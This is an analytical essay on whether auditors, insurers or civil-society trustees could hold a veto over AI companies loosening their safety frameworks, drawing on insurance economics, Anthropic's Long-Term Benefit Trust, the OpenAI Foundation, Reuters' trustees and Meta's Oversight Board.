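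The bond confirmations were also narrower than they sounded. An agency that replied gave only its view of the effect on its own rating, and an amendment could hurt investors without changing the rating. An AI auditor might similarly confirm only that a change "does not affect" last month's test results. The contract should require the auditor to answer whether the change would raise the risk of severe harm.

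### How auditors and evaluators do on the four tests

| Test | Specialist evaluators | General assurance firms | Accredited auditors, if a scheme existed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Fail at present, because companies can withdraw access | Mixed: varied income, but often valuable business with AI companies | Could pass if a central fund paid them and companies could not dismiss them |
| Expertise | Pass for some dangers, especially METR on AI research and loss of control | Pass on security controls and records, fail on most judgements about thresholds | Depends on whether the accreditor tests technical skill or only procedures |
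| Liability exposure | Low, since nonprofits have few assets | Higher on paper, but contracts often cap it | Adjustable, through compulsory insurance and penalties for skipped steps |
| Capture risk | High, through friendships, shared offices and future jobs | High, through the hope of further contracts | Moderate, if an authority rotates auditors and repeats their work |

None of the existing organisations should hold a veto on its own under the present contracts. METR comes closest to having the necessary expertise and has shown that it will disclose how much a company has redacted, but Anthropic could end the arrangement its work depends on. A general audit firm could more easily survive losing an AI client, but it would need outside specialists to understand many of the requests to loosen a framework.

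Accreditation would help with competence and discipline, but the Gujarat auditors already belonged to an official scheme when they reported 7% instead of 59%. Their reports improved after the researchers changed who chose them, who paid them and who checked their readings. Until someone makes similar changes for AI, auditors are better suited to testing the company's evidence on behalf of whichever body gives consent than to giving consent themselves.

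## Insurers

An auditor that approves a bad change may never have to compensate the people it harms. The women who sued TÜV Rheinland spent years arguing over whether a certifier owed them anything. An insurance policy states in advance what the insurer owes. If the insurer accepts a looser framework and the company then has to compensate victims, the insurer pays its share whether or not it was negligent in accepting the change. This gives it a financial reason to refuse dangerous changes.

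### How an insurer could hold consent

An insurer could make a safety framework part of a policy in four steps.

1. Before selling the policy, the insurer underwrites the framework. Its specialists read the text and the test results, estimate how likely a large claim is, and set a premium and a limit, which is the most the insurer will pay.
2. The policy lists the commitments that the premium assumes, such as a security standard or a testing interval, and makes keeping them a condition of cover.
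3. The company must tell the insurer about any loosening before it takes effect, perhaps 30 days ahead, and send the evidence for it.
4. The insurer agrees, asks for a higher premium or an extra safeguard, or refuses. If the company goes ahead after a refusal, the insurer can withdraw.

Companies usually buy very large cover in layers from many insurers, most of which follow terms that a lead insurer negotiates. The policy would have to say that the lead insurer's decision binds the others. Otherwise the company could replace whichever insurer objected and keep the rest.

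Liability policies also tend to run for a year, and many cover only claims made during that year. An insurer could agree to a loosening in March, decline to renew in December, and owe nothing when victims sue the following February. An insurer that consents should have to keep covering the company for several years.

Withdrawing cover can hurt victims, who lose a source of compensation if the company carries on uninsured. British motor insurance law requires the insurer, in most cases, to pay an injured third party even if the driver broke the policy's terms. The insurer can then recover the money from the driver. An AI policy could work the same way.

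### A veto or a price

A shipowner who wants to send a vessel into a war zone notifies the insurer, which quotes an additional premium. The owner then decides whether to sail, and usually does, although the extra cost discourages some voyages.

Under the four steps above, an AI company would be in the shipowner's position. If the insurer wanted another $5 million to accept a weaker security standard, and an earlier launch was worth $200 million, the company would pay. If the insurer refused outright, the company could still release the model uninsured. A refusal becomes a veto only if the company can't operate without the insurance, can't buy it elsewhere and can't insure itself. A law could create those conditions, and a contract could come close if the company promised its lenders or largest customers to keep the policy in force.

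Insurers have some leverage over AI companies. Trout (2025) notes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that general liability and cyber policies are practically a prerequisite for selling AI to large businesses. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which insures AI businesses, though the article also collects plenty of evidence against relying on insurers. But the insurers that sell these policies mostly don't cover the disasters that safety frameworks are meant to prevent, so they would have little reason to threaten a developer's sales over a biological-weapons threshold.

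### What insurers cover in late 2026

Until recently most policies didn't mention AI, and a claim about a chatbot's mistake might succeed under their general wording. The law firm Fenwick describes insurers ending this ambiguity, sometimes by covering AI explicitly but more often by excluding it. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for much of the industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes a definition of generative AI broad enough to include any frontier language model. One of the exclusions removes generative AI from a general liability policy's cover for bodily injury and property damage.

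In July, Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reported that interest in AI exclusions was strong but that it was unclear how many insurers were using them. By November, Lucas's *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (2026) was reporting that the exclusions were spreading through general liability policies and policies that cover professional errors.

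A few insurers, however, do cover AI failures. Munich Re has sold cover for underperforming AI systems since 2018, and the start-up Armilla began offering similar cover through Lloyd's of London in 2025. AIUC pairs its insurance with AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves). An auditor tests an agent against the standard, and the results help determine the terms of cover. This resembles underwriting a safety framework, but the standard applies to products that businesses deploy, and the typical losses are leaked data and wrong answers rather than catastrophes such as pandemics.

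Frontier developers have found it hard to buy enough insurance. Insurance Journal (2025) relayed a newspaper report that OpenAI had secured up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though another source told the newspaper that the figure was significantly lower. An executive at Aon, OpenAI's insurance broker, said insurers did not have enough capacity for companies that build models. OpenAI had also discussed setting up a captive, an insurance subsidiary that covers its parent.

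In its October 2026 prospectus for selling shares to the public, Anthropic warned that its insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). It added that even the insurance industry as a whole might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophe (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*). Insurance had already failed to fully cover a much smaller loss, Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*).

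Nobody appears to insure catastrophic AI harm in any meaningful amount. Trout considers it almost certain that existing policies exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. The AI company would have to pay until its money ran out, and the victims and any government that stepped in would bear the remaining cost.

Insurers have reason to stay away because they prefer to price risks from past losses, and AI has a short loss history. Sellers (2026), in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, describes a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits. Such records could help an insurer price a copyright policy, but they are of little use for judging whether a higher weapons threshold makes an attack more likely.

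### The limit and the loss

The figures in this example are invented, except for the $300 million insurance limit, which was reported for OpenAI but is disputed. An AI company has $300 million of insurance and $20 billion of its own assets that a court could reach. A disaster would cause $50 billion of damage, all of which the company would legally owe. A proposed loosening would raise the yearly chance of the disaster from 0.1% to 0.2%.

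| Who pays | Share of the $50 billion | Extra expected cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer | $0.3 billion (0.6%) | $0.3 million |
| Company | $20 billion (40%) | $20 million |
| Victims and taxpayers | $29.7 billion (59.4%) | $29.7 million |

The loosening costs society an average of $50 million a year and the insurer $300,000. The company has about 67 times as much at stake as the insurer. Giving the insurer the final say would therefore leave the decision to the party with the least to lose, when people usually hope insurance will involve a party with a lot to lose.

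An insurer also has a financial reason to keep the company as a client. From conversations with insurers, Trout estimates that a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover might cost 6% to 10% of the policy's limit each year. At 8%, a $300 million policy brings in $24 million a year. An insurer that cared only about this policy's expected profit would want to keep the client as long as the yearly chance of disaster stayed below 8%, which is 80 times the original risk. Real insurers also have running costs, smaller claims and capital requirements, so their cut-off would be lower, but even a much lower cut-off could be far too high.

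In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell described how people who can't pay for all the harm they might cause tend to take too little care and buy too little insurance, because they have no financial reason to worry about the part they can't pay. In the example, the company can ignore $29.7 billion of the damage, and the insurer can ignore everything above its limit.

In a 2005 paper on compulsory insurance, Shavell argues that requiring people to buy insurance improves their incentives if insurers can observe how careful they are and charge accordingly. If insurers can't, the requirement may make people less careful, because the insurer now pays for the harm. For a safety framework, the effect depends on whether the insurer can tell a harmless change from a dangerous one.

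A higher limit would help. Suppose the loosening is worth $30 million a year to the company, and the insurer raises the premium by exactly its own extra expected cost. With a $300 million limit, the change costs the company $20.3 million a year, so it goes ahead even though the expected harm to society exceeds the gain. The company would be deterred only if the premium rose by more than $10 million, which would require a limit above $10 billion. Trout estimates that any one company can buy at most about $20 billion of commercial coverage from all insurers combined. A $10 billion limit is therefore conceivable, but it is more than 30 times what OpenAI reportedly has.

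Trout thinks the judgment-proof problem matters less for the largest developers, since companies like Alphabet and Microsoft have net assets in the hundreds of billions. On this view, the stronger argument for insurance is that founders are overconfident and racing one another, while insurers specialize in assessing what could go wrong. That benefit depends more on the insurer's attention than on its share of the loss. Trout's industry contacts say policies above roughly $100 million get disproportionate attention, so even OpenAI's reported cover might be enough to get someone at the insurer to read the framework closely.

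### Do insurers make their clients safer?

Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue made the best-known case for insurers as private regulators in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012). Insurers collect information about losses from many clients, can charge careless clients more, and, once they have sold a policy, save money when they prevent an accident. American car insurers developed crash tests long before the federal road-safety agency did, and they lobbied for compulsory airbags.

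Some of the better quantitative evidence comes from underground fuel tanks. In a 2011 paper, Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White studied what happened when a state stopped paying for clean-ups from a public fund and tank owners turned to private insurance. The frequency of costly leaks fell by more than 20%. Private insurers based their premiums on each tank's risk, so owners had a reason to replace bad tanks.

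Tom Baker and Sean Griffith found much less supervision among the insurers that cover company directors against lawsuits. For *The Missing Monitor in Corporate Governance*, they interviewed people who worked in that market and found that insurers did not monitor their clients' governance while a policy was in force. In related work, they found that insurers did consider governance when setting the premium.

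The directors' insurers are a closer match for AI than the fuel-tank insurers, because their clients are large companies with good lawyers and the losses come from senior managers' decisions. It is much harder to see whether managers are about to take a foolish risk than to check whether a tank is old or corroded. AI companies also change their frameworks at any time of year, so many requests for consent would arrive mid-policy, when the directors' insurers did the least.

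Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz explain part of the weakness in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022). If an insurer pays to make a client safer, a rival can offer that client a lower premium and take the benefit. Abraham and Schwarcz accept that specialised insurers can do better.

Liability insurers pay for successful legal claims, not for harm itself, so they can save money by making a client safer or by making it harder to sue. Trout cites research by Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who found that cyber insurers help firms reduce their liability by hiring lawyers who hide damaging information. Something similar could happen with safety frameworks. If a company promises monthly tests and misses one before a disaster, the victims' lawyers can cite the missed test as evidence of negligence. The insurer's lawyers might therefore prefer a vaguer promise, and the insurer could consent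 to a loosening because it reduced the expected damages, even though it increased the danger.

The law on harm caused by AI is unsettled, and until courts have decided a few cases, an insurer might reasonably spend more on lawyers than on biologists. Duball describes one such case, a class action over the Hugging Face break-in, in which the plaintiffs argue that OpenAI can't escape responsibility by pointing out that its model acted autonomously. Strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm even if it took reasonable care, would leave less room for legal manoeuvring. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) gives this as a reason to apply strict liability to certain catastrophic AI harms.

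### What nuclear insurance has that AI lacks

Nuclear power is the strongest example of insurers helping to supervise a dangerous industry. At first, insurers would not provide enough cover, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. Insurance companies pooled $60 million per plant, the government promised another $500 million, and the law capped liability at the total. Operators of large plants must now carry $500 million of private cover for each site. If an accident costs more, all the operators contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, which brings total cover to roughly $16 billion.

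American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies, has a monopoly on the private layer. It employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants regularly and adjusts premiums based on what it finds.

The pool also has something close to a veto. Under the standard policy, whose wording appears in federal regulations, an inspector who finds an unreasonably dangerous condition can ask the operator to correct it without delay. If the operator doesn't, the insurers can suspend the cover by notifying the operator and the NRC. The operator needs this cover to meet the terms of its licence.

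| Condition | US nuclear power | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Need for cover | The operator must have it | The company can usually choose |
| Responsibility for harm | The law directs compensation through the operator's cover and removes several defences after a major accident | Courts have barely begun to decide |
| Choice of insurer | One pool for the required private cover | Rival insurers, a captive or no cover |
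| What inspectors examine | Plants that change slowly | Models that companies replace within months |
| Safety regulation | The NRC sets and enforces detailed standards | No American agency has similar powers |

Despite the pool's advantages, the NRC decides whether an operator may weaken its safety programmes. The pool would also cover little of the cost of the worst accidents. Japan's government has estimated the cost of the Fukushima disaster at more than ¥23 trillion, or roughly $150 billion. The American pool's $500 million limit is about a third of 1% of that, an even smaller share than the insurer's in the invented AI example. Fear of paying for another Fukushima therefore can't explain much of the pool's diligence. That diligence more likely comes from the pool's monopoly, its specialist staff and the regulator alongside it, none of which AI insurers currently have to the same degree.

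### Proposals for compulsory AI cover

Trout proposes requiring the few frontier developers to carry at least about $2 billion of insurance for specified catastrophes. Insurers could not exclude the usual disasters, such as biological attacks and infrastructure failures, and developers could not meet the requirement by insuring themselves through a captive insurer of their own. Trout expects ordinary insurers to refuse such large policies. The government would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, and threaten to force insurance companies into a pool if the developers didn't form one.

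*Underwriting the Agent Economy* also favours an industry mutual and suggests adding catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a specified disaster happens. But investors would know far less about the models than the developers would, so the bonds would be hard to price.

In *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, Allen (2026) proposes four policy interventions to build an insurance market that speeds up the use of AI. That aim is reasonable, but an insurer set up to achieve it would be an odd choice to guard a safety framework.

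Compulsory cover would give an insurer's refusal much more force, but the price would not always be high enough to deter a loosening. With a $2 billion limit in the invented example, the loosening would cost the company $22 million a year, still less than the $30 million it gains. The law would have to explicitly keep the old commitment in force unless the insurer agrees. It would also need to provide a quick appeal to a public body, because an insurer that could shut down a developer by itself would be acting as a licensing authority while answering to shareholders.

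A mutual insurer for AI companies would have mixed incentives. Its members would share the cost of a disaster, so they would have good reason to stop a rival from taking a reckless risk. But they would also own the insurer that was supposed to restrain them, and they might all want the same commitment loosened.

### How insurers do on the four tests

A large general insurer looks independent on paper, because it could lose an AI client without much damage to its total income. A captive insurer is not independent, since the AI company owns it. Competition weakens the independence of commercial insurers. Perhaps half a dozen companies would buy frontier catastrophe cover, and each would be a valuable account. Trout notes that insurers entering a new market may underprice their cover to win clients and gather data. An insurer that refused a change could lose the client and its data to a more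 agreeable rival at the next renewal, and colleagues selling the same company property or cyber policies might also object.

Insurers don't have enough expertise today. They know how to estimate losses and investigate claims, but few could repeat a biology evaluation or judge how fast AI is accelerating research. They could hire METR or a similar evaluator, and a specialised pool might eventually build its own staff, as the nuclear insurers did.

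Insurers are more certain to be liable for harm than any public body or auditor, because the policy commits them to pay even if their judgement was careful. But at the limits now on offer, they would cover too small a share of the losses from a catastrophe to be as cautious as the public would want.

The risk of capture is high while insurers compete for so few clients, and capture would show up in their premiums. If a company loosened several commitments and its premium stayed the same, its insurer would either have good evidence that the changes were safe or have stopped checking. A single compulsory insurer would face less commercial pressure, but if it were a mutual, owned by the developers it insured, it would still answer to them.

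No insurer should hold the veto alone under these conditions, but whoever does hold it could ask an insurer for a quote. If the limit and other terms stay the same, a doubling of the part of the premium that covers catastrophes suggests the insurer thinks the risk has roughly doubled, even if the insurer would pay only a small part of the loss. An insurer with little at stake might not investigate carefully, so the veto holder should treat the quote as a reason to question the company further and not rely on it alone.

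## Civil-society trustees

An insurer has a financial interest in a safety framework only up to the limit of its policy, and trustees usually have no money at stake. They are supposed to refuse a dangerous change because a legal document obliges them to serve a public purpose, and because whoever chose them expected them to take that duty seriously.

For this role, a civil-society trustee is someone outside the company who has a power over it and must use that power for a stated public purpose. The power can come through a trust, a foundation or a special share. In a trust, the trustees hold property or rights for the stated purpose. A foundation is a charity with its own board, and it may own part of the company. A special share carries rights that ordinary shares lack, such as the right to block one kind of decision.

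Universities and public-interest groups could instead nominate a panel. Its members would own nothing in the company, and their right to refuse would come from a contract and end with it. A right attached to a special share would be harder to remove. Anthropic and OpenAI's business are both Delaware companies, and under Delaware law a company generally can't amend its charter in a way that harms the special rights of a class of shares unless that class agrees in a separate vote. If a charter required the holder of one special share to consent to any loosening of the safety framework, the board and the ordinary shareholders could not delete that requirement on their own.

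### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic already has a trust with a special share, but the share gives the trust power over board elections, not over the company's safety framework. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, describes the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) as an independent body of "financially disinterested trustees". The trust holds the only share of Class T stock, which has no economic value but lets the trust elect and remove a majority of the directors.

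In October, four of the trust's five seats were occupied, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the trust and runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

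Anthropic's executives picked the first five trustees, according to a report quoted in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a critique of the trust. Only Shah remains from that group. Existing trustees now choose new ones "in consultation with Anthropic", as the company put it when announcing an appointment. Anthropic therefore can't dismiss a trustee whose decisions it dislikes, but trustees serve one-year terms, so each can be replaced after a year, and the company is consulted on the successor. A single term of five or six years would protect a trustee better.

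Trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, which removes the most obvious temptation. The rule against such a stake became a little harder to apply when Anthropic's shares began trading in November, because a trustee's ordinary pension fund may now own some. A sensible version would bar direct holdings and require trustees to disclose indirect ones. If trustees had a veto, the company should not be able to set their pay or cut the budget for their advisers.

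Anthropic's safety framework gives the trust more power over information than over decisions. The trust gained rights over outside reviews with version 3.2 in April 2026. It can also declare by itself that a public Risk Report leaves out too much for outsiders to judge, which can make a review compulsory. But the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve a Risk Report before sending it to the trust, and the trust is only consulted on changes to the framework.

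Anthropic's prospectus could make it awkward to give the trustees a stronger role. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the prospectus explicitly denies them authority over daily management or strategy. They work through the directors they choose and the advice they give. Anthropic could argue that a higher weapons threshold is a matter of strategy, so a right of consent would need to be an express exception.

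### Who can overrule the trust

A trust is a weak safeguard if the people it restrains can rewrite its powers. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by lawyers who had worked on the trust, explained that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could amend the arrangement without the trustees' consent, and called this a failsafe. It makes some sense, since five people who choose their own successors could otherwise run a company badly for decades. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* replied that Anthropic had not shown the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

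Just before the share offering, it was still unclear who was right. A Wall Street Journal article, published in German by Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), reported that the trust could block important decisions under undisclosed terms. A writer called loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, read the company's charter and found no clause that let other shareholders override the trust. Converting the Class T share into ordinary stock also required the trust's consent. Loops therefore inferred that any way of dismantling the trust must be in the trust agreement, which was private. A second private document, the Voting Agreement, may commit the trust to choosing directors in a certain way.

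The October prospectus shifted attention from investors to insiders. Anthropic's seven co-founders jointly hold a single Class F share with 50.1% of the vote on general matters, so public shareholders can't outvote them. Other employees get Class E stock, which has votes on a few limited matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the document as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. The Class T share has no expiry date, but KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, says Anthropic has planned for the possibility that Class T stock disappears, to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". In that case, directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public purpose.

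Protection from investors has some value, because people usually suspect investors when a company abandons an expensive promise. But it is Anthropic's chief executive, one of its founders, who proposes changes to its safety framework, not its investors. If the trust refused a loosening, the people who wanted it could override the refusal with only the employees' support, and many employees own stock that would gain value from an earlier launch.

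### Is a body that elects the board outside the company?

The LTBT mostly fits the definition of an outside party, since Anthropic cannot appoint or remove trustees at will, but its role in electing the board complicates this. When the board approves a looser framework, the trust will probably have selected most of the directors who vote. Trustees with a veto would then be reviewing the judgement of people they chose, and might hesitate to embarrass them. But a director who expects to need the trust's support may listen to its advice more carefully than to a stranger's.

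The trust's majority is weaker in practice than it sounds. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch article, describes a board check on the trust. Together, this check and the founders' rights divide the seven seats as follows.

| Seats | Who fills them | Who can interfere |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The founders, through the Class F share | Public shareholders, if most of the founders cannot agree how to vote |
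| 3 | The trust | Nobody, in ordinary circumstances |
| 1 "designated" seat | The trust | The board's nominating committee can reject the trust's choice, or its removal of the director without cause, and let employees decide |

The trust doesn't fully control the seat that raises its number of directors from three to four. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a co-founder, is to sit on the nominating committee. In late October, one of the trust's four seats was vacant, which left three directors from each side. Under the charter that loops examined, the chief executive breaks ties.

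Replacing directors is also too slow to stop a particular amendment. If the trustees object on Monday to the board's plan to narrow a security standard that Friday, they have four days to argue with the board. After that, they can remove directors, wait for the committee and perhaps an employee vote, appoint successors and hope the successors restore the old text. A model could be on sale long before then. The power to elect a board suits a general loss of confidence in management, and trustees would probably hesitate to use it over a small change to the text.

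### The OpenAI Foundation

The board of the OpenAI charity, a body with a public purpose, used such a power on 17 November 2023 when it dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Employees revolted and investors pressed for his return. Altman was back four days later, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him left, as Stokel-Walker recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026).

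The directors had the legal right to act as they did, but they chose the most drastic measure available and explained their reasons poorly. Refusing to approve one change to a safety framework would threaten fewer people's jobs and wealth, so it might not set off a revolt. Still, the episode is a reason to worry about Anthropic's employee vote, which would let a group with much to gain from the company's growth decide on a contested director.

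The charity, now the OpenAI Foundation, still appoints the directors of the business, but it is less like a trust than its name suggests. When OpenAI's reorganisation took effect in October 2025, everyone on the Foundation's board, including Altman, also sat on the board of the business, except Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the Foundation's safety committee. If the Foundation had to consent to a looser framework, nearly the same people would be requesting consent and deciding whether to give it.

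The Foundation also received a stake of about 26% in the business, then worth around $130 billion, and its charitable work depends on that stake. A refusal that took 1% off OpenAI's value would cost the Foundation $1.3 billion. No director would personally lose the money, but a director could sincerely believe that it would do more good funding medical research than delaying a model. Anthropic avoided this problem by giving the Class T share no economic rights.

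OpenAI's arrangement is stronger than Anthropic's in one respect. The Foundation's safety committee can halt a release that the company's thresholds allow, so if OpenAI loosened its framework, the committee could still judge the next model by the old standard. That is a useful backstop, but the committee would be opposing a finished product that customers were waiting for, and its power over releases does little about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If the amendment itself required the committee's consent, any dispute would happen earlier, when the company could give way more easily.

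### What Reuters' trustees gave up in 2007

The news agency Reuters has a much longer record of guardianship through a special share. In 1941, British newspapers that owned it agreed on principles for protecting it. The first was that Reuters should never pass into the hands of any one interest, group or faction. Others protected its integrity and freedom from bias.

When Reuters sold shares to the public in 1984, it gave one Founders Share to a separate company whose directors act as trustees of Reuters' principles. Reuters' rules limited any one shareholder to 15%. The Founders Share normally did not affect votes, but if someone tried to take control against the trustees' wishes, it could carry enough votes to defeat them. Trustees have come mainly from politics, diplomacy, the media and business. Judges of the European Court of Human Rights have sat on the committee that vets candidates,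 an unusually good safeguard against a company choosing its friends as trustees.

In May 2007, Thomson, a Canadian information company, agreed to buy Reuters for about £8.7 billion. Woodbridge, the Thomson family's holding company, would own roughly 53% of the combined business. That stake was far above the 15% limit and very hard to reconcile with the first principle. The trustees waived the limit for Woodbridge for as long as the Thomson family controlled it.

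Their chairman, Pehr Gyllenhammar, explained, "The future of Reuters takes precedence over the principles." He argued that the principles would mean nothing if Reuters were too weak to survive on its own. In return, the merged company adopted the principles, and Woodbridge agreed to use its votes to support the trustees on any matter they thought threatened the principles.

The waiver shows that the protection a special share provides depends on how firm its holders are. For 23 years the trustees had the power to keep any single owner from taking control, but they agreed to an exception when a buyer came along whom the management wanted. Their decision is defensible. Reuters had been through several difficult years, the new owner had promised not to interfere, and the agency has kept a good reputation since. If the trustees had refused, they might have protected the principles of a news service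 that kept shrinking.

An AI company would make the same argument about survival. Anthropic already argues that if a careful developer stopped alone, it would lose its ability to do safety research. A trustee whose duty is to help Anthropic succeed for humanity's sake could sincerely accept almost any loosening on that ground. A trust with a consent role should therefore have a narrower purpose than the company's. Its terms could require trustees to refuse any change that raises the risk of severe harm, and specify whether they may consider the company's competitive position. Otherwise each trustee will decide that privately, probably just before a launch.

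### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, created a more public-facing body, the Oversight Board, in 2020. Its members include lawyers, journalists and former politicians from many countries. They decide whether Meta was right to remove or keep particular posts, and Meta must carry out their decisions unless doing so would break the law.

Meta took some steps to make the board independent. It put $130 million into an irrevocable trust in 2019 and added $150 million in 2022. The trustees formally appoint board members and can remove them for misconduct, but not for how they decided a case. Amending the charter requires the agreement of Meta and majorities of both the trustees and the board, so Meta can't change it alone. The LTBT's powers under Anthropic's safety framework lack that protection.

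Two weaknesses remain. Meta chose the first co-chairs, who then helped it choose the other early members. The second weakness is that even an irrevocable gift runs out. A board that spends $40 million a year will use up $280 million in seven years and then need more money from the company. Members who want the board to continue therefore have a reason to avoid antagonizing the company as the money runs low.

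The most relevant limit on the Oversight Board's power is that Meta must follow its decisions on individual posts but can reject its policy recommendations, as long as it responds publicly. In January 2025 Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and relaxed its rules on hateful conduct. That April, after the new rules had been in force for over three months, the board criticised Meta for announcing the changes hastily and for publishing no assessment of their effect on human rights.

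Meta gave its outside board the power to apply the company's standards but not to block changes to them. For safety frameworks, the power to block changes is more useful. Without it, a board could rule correctly on every model it reviewed, and the company could still replace the standard the board was applying. The charter's amendment clause is worth copying, but a drafter should apply it to the safety commitments as well as to the charter itself.

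### What trustees owe, and who can sue them

Trustees have to follow the purpose of the trust, act in good faith, take reasonable care and avoid conflicts of interest. In a family trust, a beneficiary who thinks a trustee has broken these duties can go to court. A purpose trust, such as the LTBT, has a goal but no beneficiaries, so somebody else must have the right to enforce it. For charities, an attorney general usually has that right.

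According to the lawyers' 2023 account, the parties that can enforce Anthropic's trust are the company and groups of stockholders who have owned enough stock for long enough. These parties may well be conscientious, but they are also the most likely to benefit from loosening the safety framework. People who might die in a pandemic have no comparable right to enforce the trust.

The earlier liability formula sets the cut-off at (*D* + *W*) / (*C* + *W*). A trustee has no clients, so *D*, the business lost by refusing, is zero. If victims can't sue, *C*, the cost of a bad consent, is close to zero as well. That leaves only *W*, the cost of refusing a safe change. However small *W* is, the cut-off is then *W* / *W*, or 100%, so a trustee who worried only about lawsuits would agree to everything.

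Few trustees think that way, and Delaware allows a trust agreement to excuse trustees from liability for anything short of wilful misconduct, which would shrink *W*. The drafters could also fix the imbalance directly by protecting any refusal made in good faith and naming an enforcer with no stake in the company. The enforcer could sue if the trustees consented without obtaining the evidence or following the steps their rules required, and should have its own money to pay lawyers.

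Directors are in a different position from trustees. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against those of the people the company affects and its stated purpose. This lets them turn down money. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes the law professor Stavros Gadinis on Twitter's directors, who lacked that freedom and would have breached their duties by rejecting Elon Musk's very high offer even if they had thought him a bad owner. It also reports experts' view that Anthropic has wide leeway in deciding how to measure its benefit to society. Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and in a listed company they need shares worth $2 million or 2% of the total, whichever is less. The duty is so flexible that a court is unlikely to find that directors broke it by accepting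 a shorter list of insiders to guard against.

### Can trustees judge a technical change?

Mowshowitz thinks the LTBT looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and its membership supports this. Stubbs advises the government on the science of national security and can surely follow a statistical argument, but nobody on the trust in October was known mainly for testing AI models. The first trustees included Paul Christiano, who left in 2024 to join the US AI Safety Institute.

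Trustees could hire advisers, as is often suggested, but this would help them less than expert witnesses help a judge in a patent case. The judge hears experts from two opposing sides, each with a reason to expose the other's mistakes, while a trustee reviewing a safety framework would normally hear only from the company. The trustee also has to know that there is something to ask about. Anthropic called its May 2025 footnote on insiders a minor revision, and a busy former central banker could easily have accepted that description.

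So the reply works only if the trust has permanent technical staff who read every proposed change before the trustees do. Three or four specialists and a fund for outside tests might cost $3 million a year. An endowment of $75 million, well below what Meta gave the Oversight Board, would cover that at a spending rate of 4%. The trust would also need the right to see unredacted evidence and repeat tests on the company's models, because without that access its staff would know little more than what the press reports.

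Technical skill isn't the main qualification for some of the decision. Suppose the advisers agree that a looser rule would raise the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.12% and let hospitals use a better model six months earlier. Biologists have no special authority to judge whether that trade is fair to people who never agreed to it. Bernanke, who spent years making decisions from conflicting economic models, may be better prepared to judge this than many AI researchers. Trustees can reasonably leave the estimate to specialists, as long as they can tell whether it was made carefully or chosen because it was convenient.

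### Who chooses the public's representatives

Trustees who select their successors can resist the company, but they can also drift from the public they are meant to serve. As of October, all four LTBT members had built their careers in American institutions. A failure of Anthropic's safeguards could harm people in Lagos or Jakarta, who have no vote on the trust and no obvious way to complain to it.

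Outside nominators would widen the choice of trustees. A national academy of sciences, a public-health association and a consumer group could each nominate several people, and a committee with no members from the company could choose among them. Ethics boards for research on human subjects mix expertise in a similar way. American federal rules require each board to have at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no other connection to the institution. Researchers can't change an approved study without the board's agreement, except to remove an immediate hazard to the people in it. The institution appoints its own board, though, so these rules are a better model for a panel's membership than for its independence.

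Nominating groups may also have financial ties to the companies. Anthropic has put about 5% of its stock into a Public Benefit Fund, which it could use to donate to nonprofits, and its founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that Reuters reported before the listing, the fund alone would be worth about $75 billion. It could soon be hard to find an organisation working on AI that neither has nor hopes for a grant from someone connected with Anthropic. Even if the donors attach no conditions, a group that depends on their goodwill would hesitate to nominate a trustee with a reputation for refusing consent.

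The remedy is to treat grants like fees. Nominators should disclose money from every frontier developer, its founders and its foundations, and those who rely heavily on this money should lose their right to nominate. Groups outside AI, such as medical associations, could meet this rule more easily. They would know less about AI, but to nominate a trustee they only need to recognise someone sensible and stubborn.

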